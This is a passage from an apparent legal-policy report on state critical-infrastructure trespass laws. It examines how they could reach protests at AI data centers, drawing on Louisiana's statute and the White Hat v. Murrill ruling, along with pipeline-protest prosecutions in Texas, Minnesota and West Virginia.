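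Florida and Arkansas both make entry alone a felony, but they differ in what they protect. Florida's law covers electricity and telecommunications as well as gas, so a data center with a fenced substation is probably covered at least in part. ICNL describes the Arkansas law mainly in terms of oil and gas, which would leave out the servers but include a pipeline to the campus's gas plant. The Arkansas law may cover more than that, because the definitions in LegiScan's *Arkansas 2021 HB1321 Draft* (2021) mention "the contents of customer data networks" and so probably include some communications equipment.

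Arkansas is also the hardest on people who don't know the boundaries. According to Counsel Stack, entering rural land there can be trespass even if the landowner hasn't posted signs, and the offense is a felony if the land is critical infrastructure. The Arkansas Department of Corrections describes critical infrastructure as facilities that exclude unauthorized access, so a fence, guard or sign probably still matters in deciding whether the trespass is a felony.

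Most opponents want to stop a data center before it opens, so it matters whether these laws cover building sites. Texas's law covers listed facilities under construction and the equipment used to build them. A half-built substation is therefore covered, but a half-built server hall is covered only if it qualifies as telecommunications. Oklahoma's law doesn't mention construction, so a cleared field with survey stakes would not be covered unless something on the list, such as a marked power line, was already there. Tennessee's 2019 law is riskier for people protesting at a building site. A violation is a Class E felony, which carries one to six years in prison, and ICNL compares the law to North Dakota's ban on impeding construction.

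### Bills that would name data centers or widen the lists

The draft of ALEC's new model bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, lists "data centers" next to cable landing stations and internet exchange points. ALEC posted the draft before its members voted, and its summary of the 2026 annual meeting in Orlando includes the act among 74 policies approved there. The adopted text may differ from the draft, which refers to a Section 14 but ends at Section 12.

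The draft makes entering a restricted area a misdemeanor. It becomes a felony if the entry causes a financial loss above an amount each state chooses, or if the person has a previous conviction under the act. An occupation that stops work for a day at a billion-dollar site could easily cause a loss above that amount.

The model bill would also make it an offense to fly a drone to watch "industrial processes". That could include a flight to count gas turbines, even if the turbines are visible from a nearby hill.

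The draft is easier on organizations than the 2017 model. It does not multiply their fines, and a group is criminally liable only if someone acting for it commits the offense for the group's benefit, or if a senior manager approves or recklessly tolerates the offense. People who provide lodging, transport or legal help are liable only if they know their help will be used for an offense. The draft also includes a finding that lawful protest should not be a crime merely because it happens near critical infrastructure. But a finding is weaker than an exception, and the text mostly lacks the exceptions mentioned in the draft's title. It also does not mention facilities under construction.

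At the same Orlando meeting, ALEC approved a statement of principles on data centers, which calls them "critical technology infrastructure" and opposes outright bans and moratoriums. It also says large users should pay for the power equipment they need. ALEC is using the label to oppose local halts on construction and to increase penalties for trespass, but neither text has legal force until a state adopts it. Most legislatures meet again in January 2027.

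Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has come closest to covering them by statute. A law enacted in April, according to LegiList's *SB 743* (2026), extends an existing offense to the intentional destruction or damage of any "information technology system" that provides or maintains public services, utilities or other critical infrastructure. The new wording does not cover protesters who enter a site without damaging equipment.

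Illinois's *SB3093* (2026) would create felonies for damaging equipment in a critical infrastructure facility, starting with damage of $500 or less. It would also extend the state's law on trespass at nuclear plants to all critical infrastructure, but only for people who intend to damage or tamper with equipment. Senator Sue Rezin filed the bill on January 29, 2026, and by March it had only been referred to the Assignments committee. Illinois legislators have introduced similar bills repeatedly since 2019. Several were harsher on entry and would have made it a felony to knowingly enter a facility, whatever the person intended.

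Several other states have changed their lists or tried to:

- Alabama's legislature passed an act in 2025 that changed the definition of a facility and the offense of entering one (Alabama Legislature's *SB54* (2025)). A separate 2025 bill to make unauthorized entry a felony failed.
- Another Alabama bill would shorten the list by removing some public reservoirs. It was in committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *AL SB322* (2026).
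- Texas has added airports, military bases and spaceports since 2019, as FindLaw's *Texas Government Code* shows.
- In Oklahoma, LegiPlex's *House Bill 1331* (2025) would have punished people who "loiter" on property containing a facility. That word is not in the current law.
- Louisiana widened its definition in May 2026 (Louisiana Legislature's *Act 188 (HB 1033)* (2026)).

The Texas Legislature added spaceports to its list of critical infrastructure with one short bill, *S.B. No. 1198*, which amended the definition and left the offenses unchanged. A legislature could add data centers the same way, in a single line.

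Congress is considering a much smaller step on data center security. H.R. 8711, which went to two House committees on May 7, would require a strategy for defending data centers from outside attack and protecting the communities around them (Congress Docket, *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, 2026).

S. 1017, a Senate bill introduced in March 2025, is more serious for protesters. Federal law already punishes people who damage gas pipelines, and the bill would also punish "disrupting the operation or construction" of one. Anyone who violated the law, or attempted or conspired to, could go to prison for as long as 20 years. Fines could reach $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organizations. ICNL warns that the bill doesn't define "disrupting", which could cover a rally that blocks a construction road, or even a lawsuit against a pipeline's permit. The concern about rallies is realistic,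 but a court would almost certainly refuse to treat a lawsuit as a crime.

The bill does not mention data centers, but it would cover pipelines that supply their gas plants, such as the one planned across Jordan Charbonneau's farm in Putnam County, West Virginia. ICNL's tracker listed the bill as pending in August 2026, and it will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it.

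## Louisiana's trespass law from the Bayou Bridge pipeline to the Fifth Circuit

Louisiana extended its critical infrastructure trespass law to pipelines on August 1, 2018. Seventeen days later, sheriff's deputies used it to arrest three protesters and a journalist in a swamp. Two of those four, along with a protest organizer, spent six years asking federal courts to strike the law down, and they lost on June 20, 2025. Meanwhile, the legislature kept adding to the law, including wording in 2024 that may cover data centers.

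### How the law grew

The legislature created the offense of "unauthorized entry of a critical infrastructure" in 2004 as section 14:61 of the state's Revised Statutes. It covered refineries, chemical plants, power plants, ports and similar sites only if a physical barrier completely enclosed them. The maximum sentence was six years in prison, according to Justia's *2006 Louisiana Laws* (2006).

A 2015 amendment added the provision that matters most to protesters, a "remaining" clause. The clause makes it a crime to stay on the premises of critical infrastructure after an owner, lessee, custodian or other authorized person has forbidden it. It does not mention a fence, which made little difference while the list of critical infrastructure consisted of places like refineries, whose boundaries are easy to see.

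Louisiana has more than 125,000 miles of pipelines, many of them underground. The Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, drafted the amendment that added them to the law, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Corrected Memorandum Ruling* (2024). The enrolled act, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 727* (2018), covers pipelines "regardless of size or length" and any site where a listed facility is under construction. It also cut the maximum sentence from six years to five and created a separate crime of damaging critical infrastructure, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, or 20 if the damage could foreseeably threaten life or disrupt operations.

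The act made one change in the protesters' favor that few people seem to have noticed. The old definition of critical infrastructure was not restricted to the facilities it listed ("shall include but not be limited to"). The new one begins with "means", so a prosecutor now has to show that a facility is one of the listed types.

The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *White Hat v. Murrill* (Graves, 2025) wrongly includes "wireline and wireless communications and data network facilities" in the definition it quotes as the 2018 text. *House Bill No. 507* (Louisiana Legislature, 2024) added those words, and the *Résumé Digest, Act 565 (HB 507)* (Louisiana Legislature, 2024) lists them as new law from August 1, 2024.

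| Year | Act | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 157 | Creates the offense for fenced sites |
| 2015 | 366 | Adds remaining after an order to leave, false identity papers and marked restricted areas |
| 2018 | 692 | Adds pipelines and building sites, closes the list, widens the savings clause |
| 2024 | 565 | Adds data network facilities and flood controls, with longer sentences for repeat offenses and during emergencies |
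| 2025 | 26 | Changes the wording to "data network internet facilities", adds their wires and equipment, and adds manufacturing facilities |
| May 2026 | 188 | Adds airports, government facilities, military installations and oil exploration platforms |
| August 2026 | 804 | Adds drones, hacking, drinking water systems and oilfield sites, and makes the offense a possible basis for a terrorism charge |

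The Louisiana Legislature had passed the emergency penalty once before, in 2020. *HB No. 197* set a sentence of three to 15 years at hard labor for entering critical infrastructure during a declared state of emergency, but the governor vetoed it that June (BillTrack50, 2020). The 2024 act contains the same prison term.

The House passed Act 188 of 2026 by 95–0 and the Senate by 36–0, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB1033* (2026), and the governor signed it on May 15. Nobody voted against Act 804, also from 2026, in its final votes (LegiScan's *LA HB429* (2026)). The enrolled text of Act 188, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026), adds spaceports, postal facilities and landing strips to the list but does not mention data centers.

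### What the offense requires today

The current law combines the text in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized entry of a critical infrastructure* with the two 2026 acts. A person can now commit the offense in six ways:

- entering a site intentionally and without authority, if a physical barrier completely encloses or surrounds it
- using false identity papers to get in
- remaining on the premises after an authorized person has forbidden it, orally or in writing
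- entering a marked restricted area inside a barrier
- flying a drone without express permission over a site with a barrier, or over a marked restricted area
- maliciously hacking the cameras, computers or control systems that run or guard the site

Louisiana prosecutors, unlike those in Texas, do not have to show that a person who entered or stayed meant to damage or interrupt anything.

A first offense carries up to five years in prison, with or without hard labor, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A second carries six months to ten years, a fine of $500 to $4,000, or both. During a state of emergency, a prison term of three to 15 years is mandatory. The governor or the head of a parish (county) can declare one. The act does not require the emergency to be connected to the facility, so a hurricane declaration might be enough to turn a possible fine into at least three years in prison.

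Act 804 goes further. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026), unauthorized entry is terrorism if the person intends to influence government policy "by intimidation or coercion", and the sentence is five to 20 years at hard labor. Almost every protest aims to influence policy, so a verdict could depend on how a jury understands "coercion". A peaceful sit-in should not qualify, but a prosecutor could still threaten the charge to get a guilty plea to a lesser offense.

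The law has had a savings clause since 2004. It was originally a single sentence protecting lawful assembly and peaceful petition, including in labor disputes, and the 2018 act expanded it to three parts. One protects "lawful assembly and peaceful and orderly petition, picketing, or demonstration" on legitimate matters of public interest. Another protects lawful fishing, hunting, boating and birdwatching in open areas around a pipeline. The third protects landowners' use of their own property.

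The clause protects only lawful assembly, such as picketing on a public road. Someone who stays on private land after the owner has told her to leave is probably already trespassing, so the clause does not protect her. It may still help persuade a police officer not to make an arrest at the roadside.

### The arrests in the Atchafalaya Basin

The Bayou Bridge pipeline connects an oil hub in Nederland, Texas, with refineries in Louisiana. It crosses the Atchafalaya Basin, the country's largest wetland, and in St. Martin Parish it runs through a 38-acre tract that was reachable only by boat. More than 400 people owned shares in the tract. The pipeline company had agreements with about 350 of them and asked a state court to let it take the other shares, but it began building before the court ruled.

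Opponents formed a group called L'eau Est La Vie ("water is life") and camped in the swamp to obstruct the work. French (2023) reported in *A Weapon by the State to Silence Our Voices* that police had arrested probably 50 people by the end of July 2018, all for misdemeanors. The protesters' lawyer, Bill Quigley, said that "the exact same conduct" led to felony arrests after August 1. This is a defense lawyer's recollection, but it is what one would expect, since the legislature had raised the penalty for being there while the protest stayed the same.

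On August 18, deputies arrested Ramon Mejía, an Iraq War veteran from Dallas, two other protesters, and Karen Savage, a journalist on assignment for the news site The Appeal. Savage had a letter from one of the co-owners giving her permission to be there. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Appeals court dismisses First Amendment claims in pipeline protest reporting case*, she showed an officer a photograph of the letter and urged him to call the owner, but he declined.

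The deputies had their own document, a statement in which another co-owner barred protesters and authorized the company to file trespass complaints for him. The deputies also stated in their affidavits that Savage and Mejía were beneath a "sky pod" that hung in a tree from a rope attached to the pipeline, which forced the crew to stop work. Savage says she was taking pictures and was not on the contested part of the land.

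A second confrontation, on September 3, involved 30 to 35 protesters. The deputies alleged that some of them climbed on construction equipment, threw mud into an excavator's exhaust and fuel tank, and locked a guard shack and took the key. The protesters agreed to leave if the workers left too, but came back when the machines started again. Two weeks later deputies arrested Savage again, along with Anne White Hat, a Sicangu Lakota organizer who had helped found the group. If the allegations were true, at least some of this conduct was illegal under older laws.

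In all, deputies arrested Savage and 16 protesters under the amended law. The complaint in the later lawsuit also alleges that private security officers used the law to arrest three people paddling on navigable water, and that the sheriff's office made them post bond.

District Attorney Bofill Duhé never filed formal charges, and on July 13, 2021, nearly three years after the first arrests, he confirmed that he would not prosecute. In December 2018, a state court had given the company the remaining shares in the land but ordered it to compensate the owners who had refused. According to the dissenting judge in the Fifth Circuit, the state courts found that the company was itself trespassing when it called the police.

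Savage faced up to ten years in prison on two felony counts, though neither she nor White Hat was ever formally charged. Savage was afraid she would lose her bail if she was arrested again, so she barely covered the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and she watched the January 6 attack on the Capitol on television. White Hat, a single mother of three, woke one night to pounding on a door down the street, where US marshals were making an arrest, and thought they had come for her. She told French that she could not relax until the four-year deadline for charges had passed, about a year after Duhé's announcement.

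### Who could sue

Thirteen plaintiffs filed the case in May 2019 against the attorney general, the district attorney and the sheriff of St. Martin Parish. They were the three people who had been arrested (White Hat, Mejía and Savage), several co-owners of the swamp, and three advocacy groups and two of their leaders. Only White Hat, Mejía and Savage remained as plaintiffs by the time a court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

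The attorney general left the case first. People generally cannot sue a state in federal court without its consent, but they can sue an official to stop enforcement of an unconstitutional law if that official has a real role in enforcing it. Judge James Graves, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, held that the attorney general had no such role. Louisiana's constitution puts district attorneys in charge of prosecutions, and the plaintiffs had not alleged any specific act of enforcement by the attorney general.

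That also ended the case for the advocacy groups. They had organized protests at pipelines and said that fear of the penalties would make them do less. But they conceded that only a court order against the attorney general could remedy this, because their activities were not confined to one parish.

The landowners came closer to winning, because Graves accepted that arresting guests they had invited might infringe their property rights and freedom of association. But the landowners lost because they had not said they planned to host more protests, and a plaintiff who wants a court to prevent a future injury needs concrete plans.

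White Hat, Mejía and Savage could sue because they had faced prosecution and said they had cut back on protesting for fear of it. They challenged the law both on its face and as applied to their own arrests. The deadline for charging them passed while the case was pending, and the courts then dismissed the as-applied claims as moot, leaving only the facial challenge. A prosecutor can therefore keep a court from ruling on whether an arrest was constitutional by letting the deadline run out. The dismissal probably did not change the result here, because Graves added in a footnote that his reasoning on the facial claims could also dispose of the as-applied ones.

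### Where a pipeline's premises end

In their vagueness claim, the plaintiffs challenged the remaining clause, asking how anyone could know where the "premises" of a pipeline begin and end when the pipe may lie unmarked under a park, a highway or a friend's field.

The district court had answered by reading the clause narrowly, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. In this reading, "premises" means property from which the owner, lessee or custodian of the critical infrastructure has a right under state law to exclude people. Nobody ordinarily has that right on a public sidewalk or in a park, so the clause doesn't apply there. The attorney general's office, which had returned to the case to defend the law, adopted the same reading and set out what the police would need to find:

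- a pipeline or pipeline construction site on private land, or on public land that is not open to the public
- a request to leave from someone with legal authority to make it
- a refusal to leave

The state's best argument is that a person who accidentally walks over a buried pipe commits a felony only if she refuses to leave after being warned. Graves added that property records show who controls a piece of land, and that construction crews usually mark their right-of-way with flags or signs, as they had in the swamp with survey stakes.

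The plaintiffs' best argument is that a warning counts only if the person who gives it has the authority to do so. Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting only on this point, agreed. He wrote that a person could commit the crime by staying on a friend's land, at the friend's invitation, after a co-owner she had never met told her to leave. In his view, the majority's reading in practice forces people to obey anyone who claims to be in charge, as happened in the swamp, where deputies made arrests "on the word of the actual trespasser".

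Higginson also found no basis in the statute for exempting public places. He pointed out that public property does have custodians, since police officers and guards can order people out of government buildings. The alleged arrests of paddlers on public water also suggested to him that officers had not read the law narrowly. The majority replied that officials made their conflicting statements before the district court settled the law's meaning.

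Higginson's dissent is more persuasive than the state's argument on co-owned land, where a visitor has no practical way to find out whose instructions count. The state has a stronger case where one owner holds clear title, as at most data center sites, so the strongest part of the dissent would be of little use to people who protest there.

The narrow reading also protects people less than it seems to, because a federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind Louisiana's courts. The majority relied heavily on the attorney general's adoption of the reading, after holding that the attorney general does not enforce this law. District Attorney Duhé, who does enforce it, took no position on whether the law was constitutional. A defendant in state court can cite the ruling, and a judge will probably follow it, but another district attorney could argue for a broader reading.

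### The free speech claims

The plaintiffs argued that the law punished a point of view. An oil industry group had drafted the amendment because of pipeline protests, and legislators had dropped a proposal to require actual damage. The savings clause also covers only "legitimate" matters of public interest, which they said let the police decide whose cause was legitimate. Graves answered that a trespass law does not restrict opinion just because one side's conduct prompted it. He read the savings clause as merely preserving rights people already had.

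The overbreadth claim failed once the court had narrowed the law. It could succeed only if the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. The law no longer applied to sidewalks and parks. Private owners can exclude protesters, and the government can exclude them from property it doesn't open to the public, such as a nuclear plant.

The court also asked whether the law restricted expression more than necessary. The plaintiffs argued that the state could punish damage instead of presence. Graves replied that someone can cause a blackout by flipping a switch, without damaging anything, so the state has a reason to keep people out. That is a good reason to punish entry to a working substation, but a weaker one for charging someone with a felony for being beside an unfinished pipeline with no oil in it, though the court also mentioned the danger to trespassers themselves.

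After the ruling, a lawyer for Savage told the Press Freedom Tracker that the team was considering its next steps. She said the limit to private and closed public property was important but agreed with Higginson that the law was still unconstitutional. There is no sign that the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court has taken up the case.

### A picket outside an AI data center

Suppose a company is building an AI data center on 900 acres of former farmland in a rural parish. A fence surrounds the server halls and a gas plant, but the fields along the road are unfenced. A resident pickets on the shoulder of the public road, then steps onto the grass to get away from traffic. A guard tells her to leave, and she stays.

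| What the resident does | Does section 14:61 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pickets on the road | No. The road is not the company's premises, and the savings clause protects lawful picketing. |
| Steps onto the open field | No. The entry offenses require a barrier or false papers. Ordinary trespass law might apply. |
| Goes back to the road when the guard tells her to | No. She has not remained. |
| Ignores a "no trespassing" sign, but nobody speaks to her | Probably not. An owner can forbid entry in writing, but both courts described the offense as refusing an instruction to leave. |
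| Stays after the guard's order | Yes, if the field is part of the premises of a listed facility. |
| Flies a camera drone over the fenced gas plant | Yes, since August 1, 2026, unless she has express permission. |

The outcome then depends on whether the site is on the list. The list currently includes "wireline and wireless communications and data network internet facilities" and the equipment and wires connected to them. This comes closer to describing a data center than "telecommunications services" in the Texas law does, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that a building full of networked servers is a data network facility in the ordinary sense.

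The words around the phrase favor the resident. They concern phone lines, wireless service, broadcast equipment, fiber optics and wires used "for transmission from the facilities", which suggests places that carry communications rather than store or process data. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 26 (SB 22)* (2025) describes the 2025 change only as adding equipment and wires. Legislators also used different words for data storage in a law to keep foreign adversaries out of the state's infrastructure. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 251* (2026) lists certain "information storage systems" separately from telecommunications networks.

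A data center that hosts websites and cloud services for customers would probably count as critical infrastructure, because much of its work is moving data over the internet. For a campus that only trains AI models, the question is open, and a defendant would have a fair chance of winning. A campus that runs a chatbot for users falls somewhere between. A resident could not tell from a sign at the gate whether the law covers the site, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the three types.

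If the data center counts as critical infrastructure, its building site does too once construction is under way, so a field for which the company is still seeking permits is not covered.

The prosecutor may not need to rely on the servers, because the gas plant is an electrical power generating facility, which the law covers even during construction. The prosecutor would then have to show that the field is part of the plant's premises, which the Fifth Circuit reads as the property from which the owner of the critical infrastructure can exclude people. If the same company owns the plant and all 900 acres, a prosecutor could argue that the premises include the grass by the road. The Fifth Circuit's reading kept pipelines from turning public parks into felony zones, but it could turn a whole private campus into one. A court might well limit the premises to the plant and the land around it, and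 the argument would mostly disappear if a separate utility owned the plant.

A careful organizer in Louisiana would therefore tell people to stay on the public road, and to return to it at once if anyone orders them off private land, even if they think the order is invalid.

Act 188 may also have extended the law to public hearings, where most opponents of data centers make their case. It made "government facilities" critical infrastructure without defining the term, and a parish hall is a government facility. A resident who refuses to leave a zoning hearing after the chair orders her out has arguably remained on the premises after someone with authority forbade it. The savings clause and the First Amendment would protect her while she was speaking in turn, but perhaps not after a valid order to leave for disrupting the meeting. In 2025, Graves included government buildings among the places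 where the clause on remaining does not apply. The legislature added government facilities the next year, and no court appears to have decided how Graves and the amendment fit together.

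## Pipeline prosecutions in Texas, Minnesota and West Virginia

None of Louisiana's 17 arrests under its 2018 law led to a formal charge. Prosecutors in Texas, Minnesota and West Virginia did charge pipeline protesters with infrastructure offenses, but most cases with known outcomes ended in a dismissal or a plea to an ordinary offense. A Minnesota jury returned the one known conviction, and an appeals court reversed it. The defendants still faced years of waiting, other charges and, in West Virginia, lawsuits from the pipeline company.

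### The Houston Ship Channel protest

The Texas law took effect on September 1, 2019. On September 12, the day of a Democratic presidential debate in Houston, eleven Greenpeace activists lowered themselves on ropes from the nearby Fred Hartman Bridge while others helped from the roadway. They hung banners over a shipping channel that carries about 700,000 barrels of oil a day. According to French, the activists had heard about the new law beforehand. They meant to stay for 24 hours, but after about 18 hours, sheriff's deputies came down from the bridge and arrested them in midair.

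The Harris County district attorney's office charged 31 people with felonies punishable by up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inside Climate News' *Greenpeace Activists Avoid Felony Charges Following a Protest Near Houston's Oil Port* called these the first charges that prosecutors had filed under any of the new state laws.

The facts suited the prosecution unusually well. Texas punishes people who interrupt a listed facility's operations or intend to, and these protesters set out to close a port channel and did. Greenpeace's lawyers argued that the protesters still hadn't broken the law. The extent of the harm is debatable, because a Coast Guard officer told Grist that fog routinely closes parts of the channel and that most ship operators plan for delays.

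On March 4, 2020, a grand jury indicted the protesters only for obstructing a roadway, a misdemeanor. Accounts differ on who dropped the felony charges. Hampton (2020), in *Jury Opposes Felony Charges for Protesters Who Shut Houston Ship Channel*, reported for Reuters that the jurors refused the felony indictments the district attorney wanted. Inside Climate News reported that prosecutors had downgraded the charges earlier that day. If Hampton is right, ordinary Texans thought a felony was too severe even on strong facts. If prosecutors backed down first, they may have doubted that the felony law applied. The office's spokesman said only that prosecutors had "presented all the evidence to grand jurors for consideration", which is consistent with either account.

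The misdemeanors took much longer to resolve. In November 2021, 25 defendants settled, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greenpeace Settles State Charges for Houston Ship Channel Protest* (2021). Each paid $250 in court costs, Greenpeace agreed to repay local agencies about $58,000, and prosecutors agreed to dismiss the charges within six months. The spokesman had earlier put the cost to taxpayers at $420,000. Another 22 federal charges, for obstructing navigable waters, ended in May 2022 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops a case if the defendants meet its conditions. The main condition was paying some police costs, according to Common Dreams' *Climate Activists Who Blocked Houston Bridge to Fossil Fuel Traffic Cleared* (2022). If everyone met the terms of the agreements, no one was convicted on any charge.

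Rico Sisney, who hung from the bridge for more than 12 hours, told French that some of the defendants lost job opportunities. The group also learned that if any of them were arrested again, all of them would face consequences. Two others, Jonathan Butler and Brianna Gibson, told Grist soon after the protest that they were worried about having a felony record. Gibson was helping to support her mother and her brother's children.

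They faced the felony charge for about six months, and the misdemeanor and federal cases went on for roughly two years after that. Any criminal case over the bridge would therefore have caused some of the hardship Sisney describes. The new law added the fear of prison in the first months and perhaps strengthened the prosecutors' position when they offered something less.

### Line 3 in Minnesota

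Minnesota is a useful comparison because it never passed a version of the ALEC bill; Governor Dayton vetoed one in 2018. An older law, *Minnesota Statutes 609.6055* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024), makes trespass on a pipeline, a utility or a critical public service facility a gross misdemeanor, punishable by up to about a year in jail. A person commits the offense by entering without permission where signs forbid entry, by refusing to leave, or by returning within six months of an order to stay away.

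Prosecutors had used the state's infrastructure offenses before Line 3. In 2016 they charged four climate activists with damaging pipeline facilities, trespassing on them, or helping others to do so, after an attempt to shut down oil pipelines by turning the valves by hand. According to Climate Case Chart's entry on *State v. Klapstein*, a judge allowed the four to argue necessity, the defense that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Their case ended in October 2018 without a conviction.

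Line 3 carries oil from Alberta to Superior, Wisconsin. When the Canadian company Enbridge replaced the Minnesota stretch in 2020 and 2021, Indigenous activists led protests along its 330-mile route, and police made more than 900 arrests. Prosecutors filed 967 criminal cases, according to the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group. By September 2023, prosecutors or the courts had dismissed the vast majority, some for lack of probable cause and others through negotiated agreements. Fewer than 20 were still open. No published count separates the infrastructure trespass charges from the rest, which included unlawful assembly, public nuisance, and felony charges of theft and obstruction.

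In Minnesota, outcomes varied by county. MPR News' *Oil and water* (2022) reported that a Hubbard County judge had dismissed several felony theft cases against protesters who locked themselves down. In Clearwater County, the sheriff's office arrested 51 people at Camp Firelight, a prayer camp near the headwaters of the Mississippi. Clearwater County dropped the charges against the last ten defendants in April 2023, according to Native News Online's *Wadena County Dismisses Remaining Charges Against Winona LaDuke in Line 3 Case*. Aitkin County prosecuted for longer than most, and its cases best show how the infrastructure offense worked.

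On January 9, 2021, about 200 people marched along a rural road in Minnesota to a pipeline construction site, and 20 or 30 of them went onto it. Police ordered them to disperse, and they left. Weeks later the county cited Winona LaDuke, Tania Aubid and Dawn Goodwin, three Anishinaabe women it considered leaders. Each faced several charges, including gross misdemeanor trespass. In September 2023, Judge Leslie Metzen dismissed all the charges under a rarely used state law that lets a judge end a case in the interest of justice. She wrote that "to criminalize their behavior would be the crime" and noted that Enbridge had finished the pipeline anyway.

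A jury convicted Marian Moore, a Minneapolis woman who took part in what appears to have been the same gathering, of trespass on a pipeline and two lesser offenses. The Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed all three convictions on March 10, 2025, according to KAXE's *MN appeals court reverses Aitkin County convictions of Line 3 protester* (2025). Because the trespass law is written in the present tense, the judges held that it applies only where a pipeline is in place and operating. On the day of the gathering, workers were still laying pipe and no oil was flowing.

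That reading could help people who protest while a data center's gas line is still under construction, but the opinion carries little weight. The court marked it nonprecedential, so other judges don't have to follow it, and the state filed no brief to defend the convictions. The reading would not help anyone in Texas or Louisiana, where the laws explicitly cover construction sites.

The most serious Line 3 charge to reach a jury in Aitkin County was felony obstruction, which is not an infrastructure law charge. In August 2021, Mylene Vialard, a protester from Colorado, sat in a hammock hung from a 25-foot bamboo structure on the access road to an Enbridge pump station. As officers approached in a bucket truck, she and another protester locked their arms together inside a pipe. A jury convicted her in 2023, and the judge gave her a year of unsupervised probation.

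The appeals court overturned that verdict too, in August 2025, and ordered a new trial. The state conceded five instances of misconduct by the prosecutor, Garrett Slyva. He had told jurors, for example, that they could "draw reasonable inferences off of what's not in evidence", according to KAXE's *Court reverses Line 3 protester conviction, citing prosecutor misconduct* (2025). But the court found enough evidence to support a conviction, so Vialard could still be convicted at a second trial. There is no public sign of how her case ended. Nesterak reported in the Minnesota Reformer that Slyva had also handled many of the Line 3 cases that courts or prosecutors later dismissed, including LaDuke's.

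Enbridge paid for much of the policing, reimbursing state and local agencies $8.6 million through an account set up by Minnesota's utility regulator. That included more than $17,000 for sending nearly 40 officers to the January 9 gathering. Defense lawyers argued in several cases that the payments violated their clients' right to due process, but no judge agreed.

Minnesota's experience suggests that a state can prosecute hundreds of protesters without a new infrastructure law. It also suggests that most of those cases will fail, though the people charged may wait two years or more to find out.

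### Rocking chairs and cement in West Virginia

West Virginia passed its law in spring 2020, after protesters had obstructed the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 300-mile gas line through Virginia and West Virginia, for two years. A 2024 Guardian investigation based on public records found that a lobbyist for two oil and gas trade groups had emailed a draft bill to a legislative committee's lawyer in January 2020, nine days before the bill appeared. The bill's sponsor, John Kelly, told a constituent that the gas industry had asked for it because protesters had entered a drilling site and destroyed equipment.

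Residents who opposed the bill won an important change. An early version made it a felony to enter a site intending to impede its operations. The final law required at least $2,500 in damage for a felony, with up to five years in prison. Without that much damage, a person who chained himself to a drill would face a misdemeanor.

Prosecutors charged nobody under the law for more than three years, partly because courts had stopped construction for almost two of them. Congress forced the project through in June 2023, and protesters came back. Police in the two states made 48 arrests in the months that followed. Prosecutors used the 2020 law to charge eight of the people arrested in West Virginia, six of them senior citizens, according to Nina Lakhani and Hilary Beaumont's Guardian report, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *Fear and intimidation*.

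Six of the eight were at the Greenbrier River on September 7, 2023. Four sat in rocking chairs across an access road, each with a foot in a barrel of cement, and two locked themselves to a drill. Months later all six pleaded guilty to simple trespass and paid $100 fines plus court costs, and prosecutors dropped the other charges.

Jerome Wagner, a retired engineer, got a much heavier sentence. In November 2023 he locked himself to a drilling machine in a 25-foot pit. Prosecutors charged him with trespass, two counts of obstructing an officer and one count under the infrastructure law. He pleaded guilty to obstruction, and the judge sentenced him to 12 months in jail with eight suspended. He served 60 days. The eighth defendant, Rachel Berkrot, chained herself to an excavator in a national forest in April 2024 and faced up to two years in jail on three misdemeanor charges. No outcome in her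 case appears to be public.

Wagner went to jail for an offense that existed long before 2020, and the Greenbrier six pleaded to one that carries a small fine. The infrastructure charges can still do harm. Nick Robinson of ICNL told French that people facing a heavy charge may take a plea even if they think they are innocent. A charge that prosecutors drop in exchange for a guilty plea has helped produce that plea, but a count of convictions would miss its effect. How much it helped is hard to say, because nobody knows what the six would have done if they had faced only trespass and obstruction charges.

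The same pipeline crosses Virginia, where efforts to pass a similar law have failed, so cases there allow a partial comparison. In 2021 a Virginia judge sentenced two people who had occupied tree stands on the pipeline's route to 158 and 254 days in jail for obstructing justice and interfering with the company's property rights, according to the Associated Press' *Pipeline tree stand protesters get jail time, fines* (2021). Another judge ordered them to repay the company more than $140,000. But ZNetwork's *Pipeline Resistance Gets the Goods* reports that twelve later defendants in Virginia, some of whom had faced felonies, received only community service. In these cases the judge and the length of the protest seem to have mattered more than whether the state had a special law.

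Mountain Valley's lawsuits may have frightened people more than the criminal cases did. By the time of Lakhani and Beaumont's report, the company had filed 13 suits against at least 51 people and two alleged organizations since construction resumed. It sought at least $45,629 from the Greenbrier six, plus punitive damages that could reach half a million dollars under state law. In one Virginia suit, it claimed $4.35 million without explaining how it reached the figure. The suit against Wagner ended in June 2025 without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *Mountain Valley Settles Trespass Suit Against Pipeline Protester* (2025) reported that the company dropped its claims in return for a permanent court order that bars him from unlawfully entering its sites or interfering with them.

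In 2024, West Virginia's legislators broadened the offenses in the law and raised the maximum sentence for some second felonies to ten years.

### How often prosecutors have used the laws

| Protest | People arrested | Charged with an infrastructure offense | Convicted of it | Time from protest to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota pipeline valves, 2016 | 4 | 4 | 0 | About 2 years |
| Bayou Bridge, Louisiana, 2018 | 17 under the new law | 0 | 0 | Nearly 3 years |
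| Houston Ship Channel, Texas, 2019 | About 30 | 31 | 0 | 6 months for the felony, 26 for state misdemeanors, 32 for federal charges |
| Line 3, Minnesota, 2020–21 | More than 900 | No published count | At least 1, reversed in 2025 | From about 2 years to more than 4 |
| Mountain Valley, West Virginia, 2023–24 | 48, including Virginia | 8 | None known, with one outcome unpublished | About a year or less for seven people, unknown for one |

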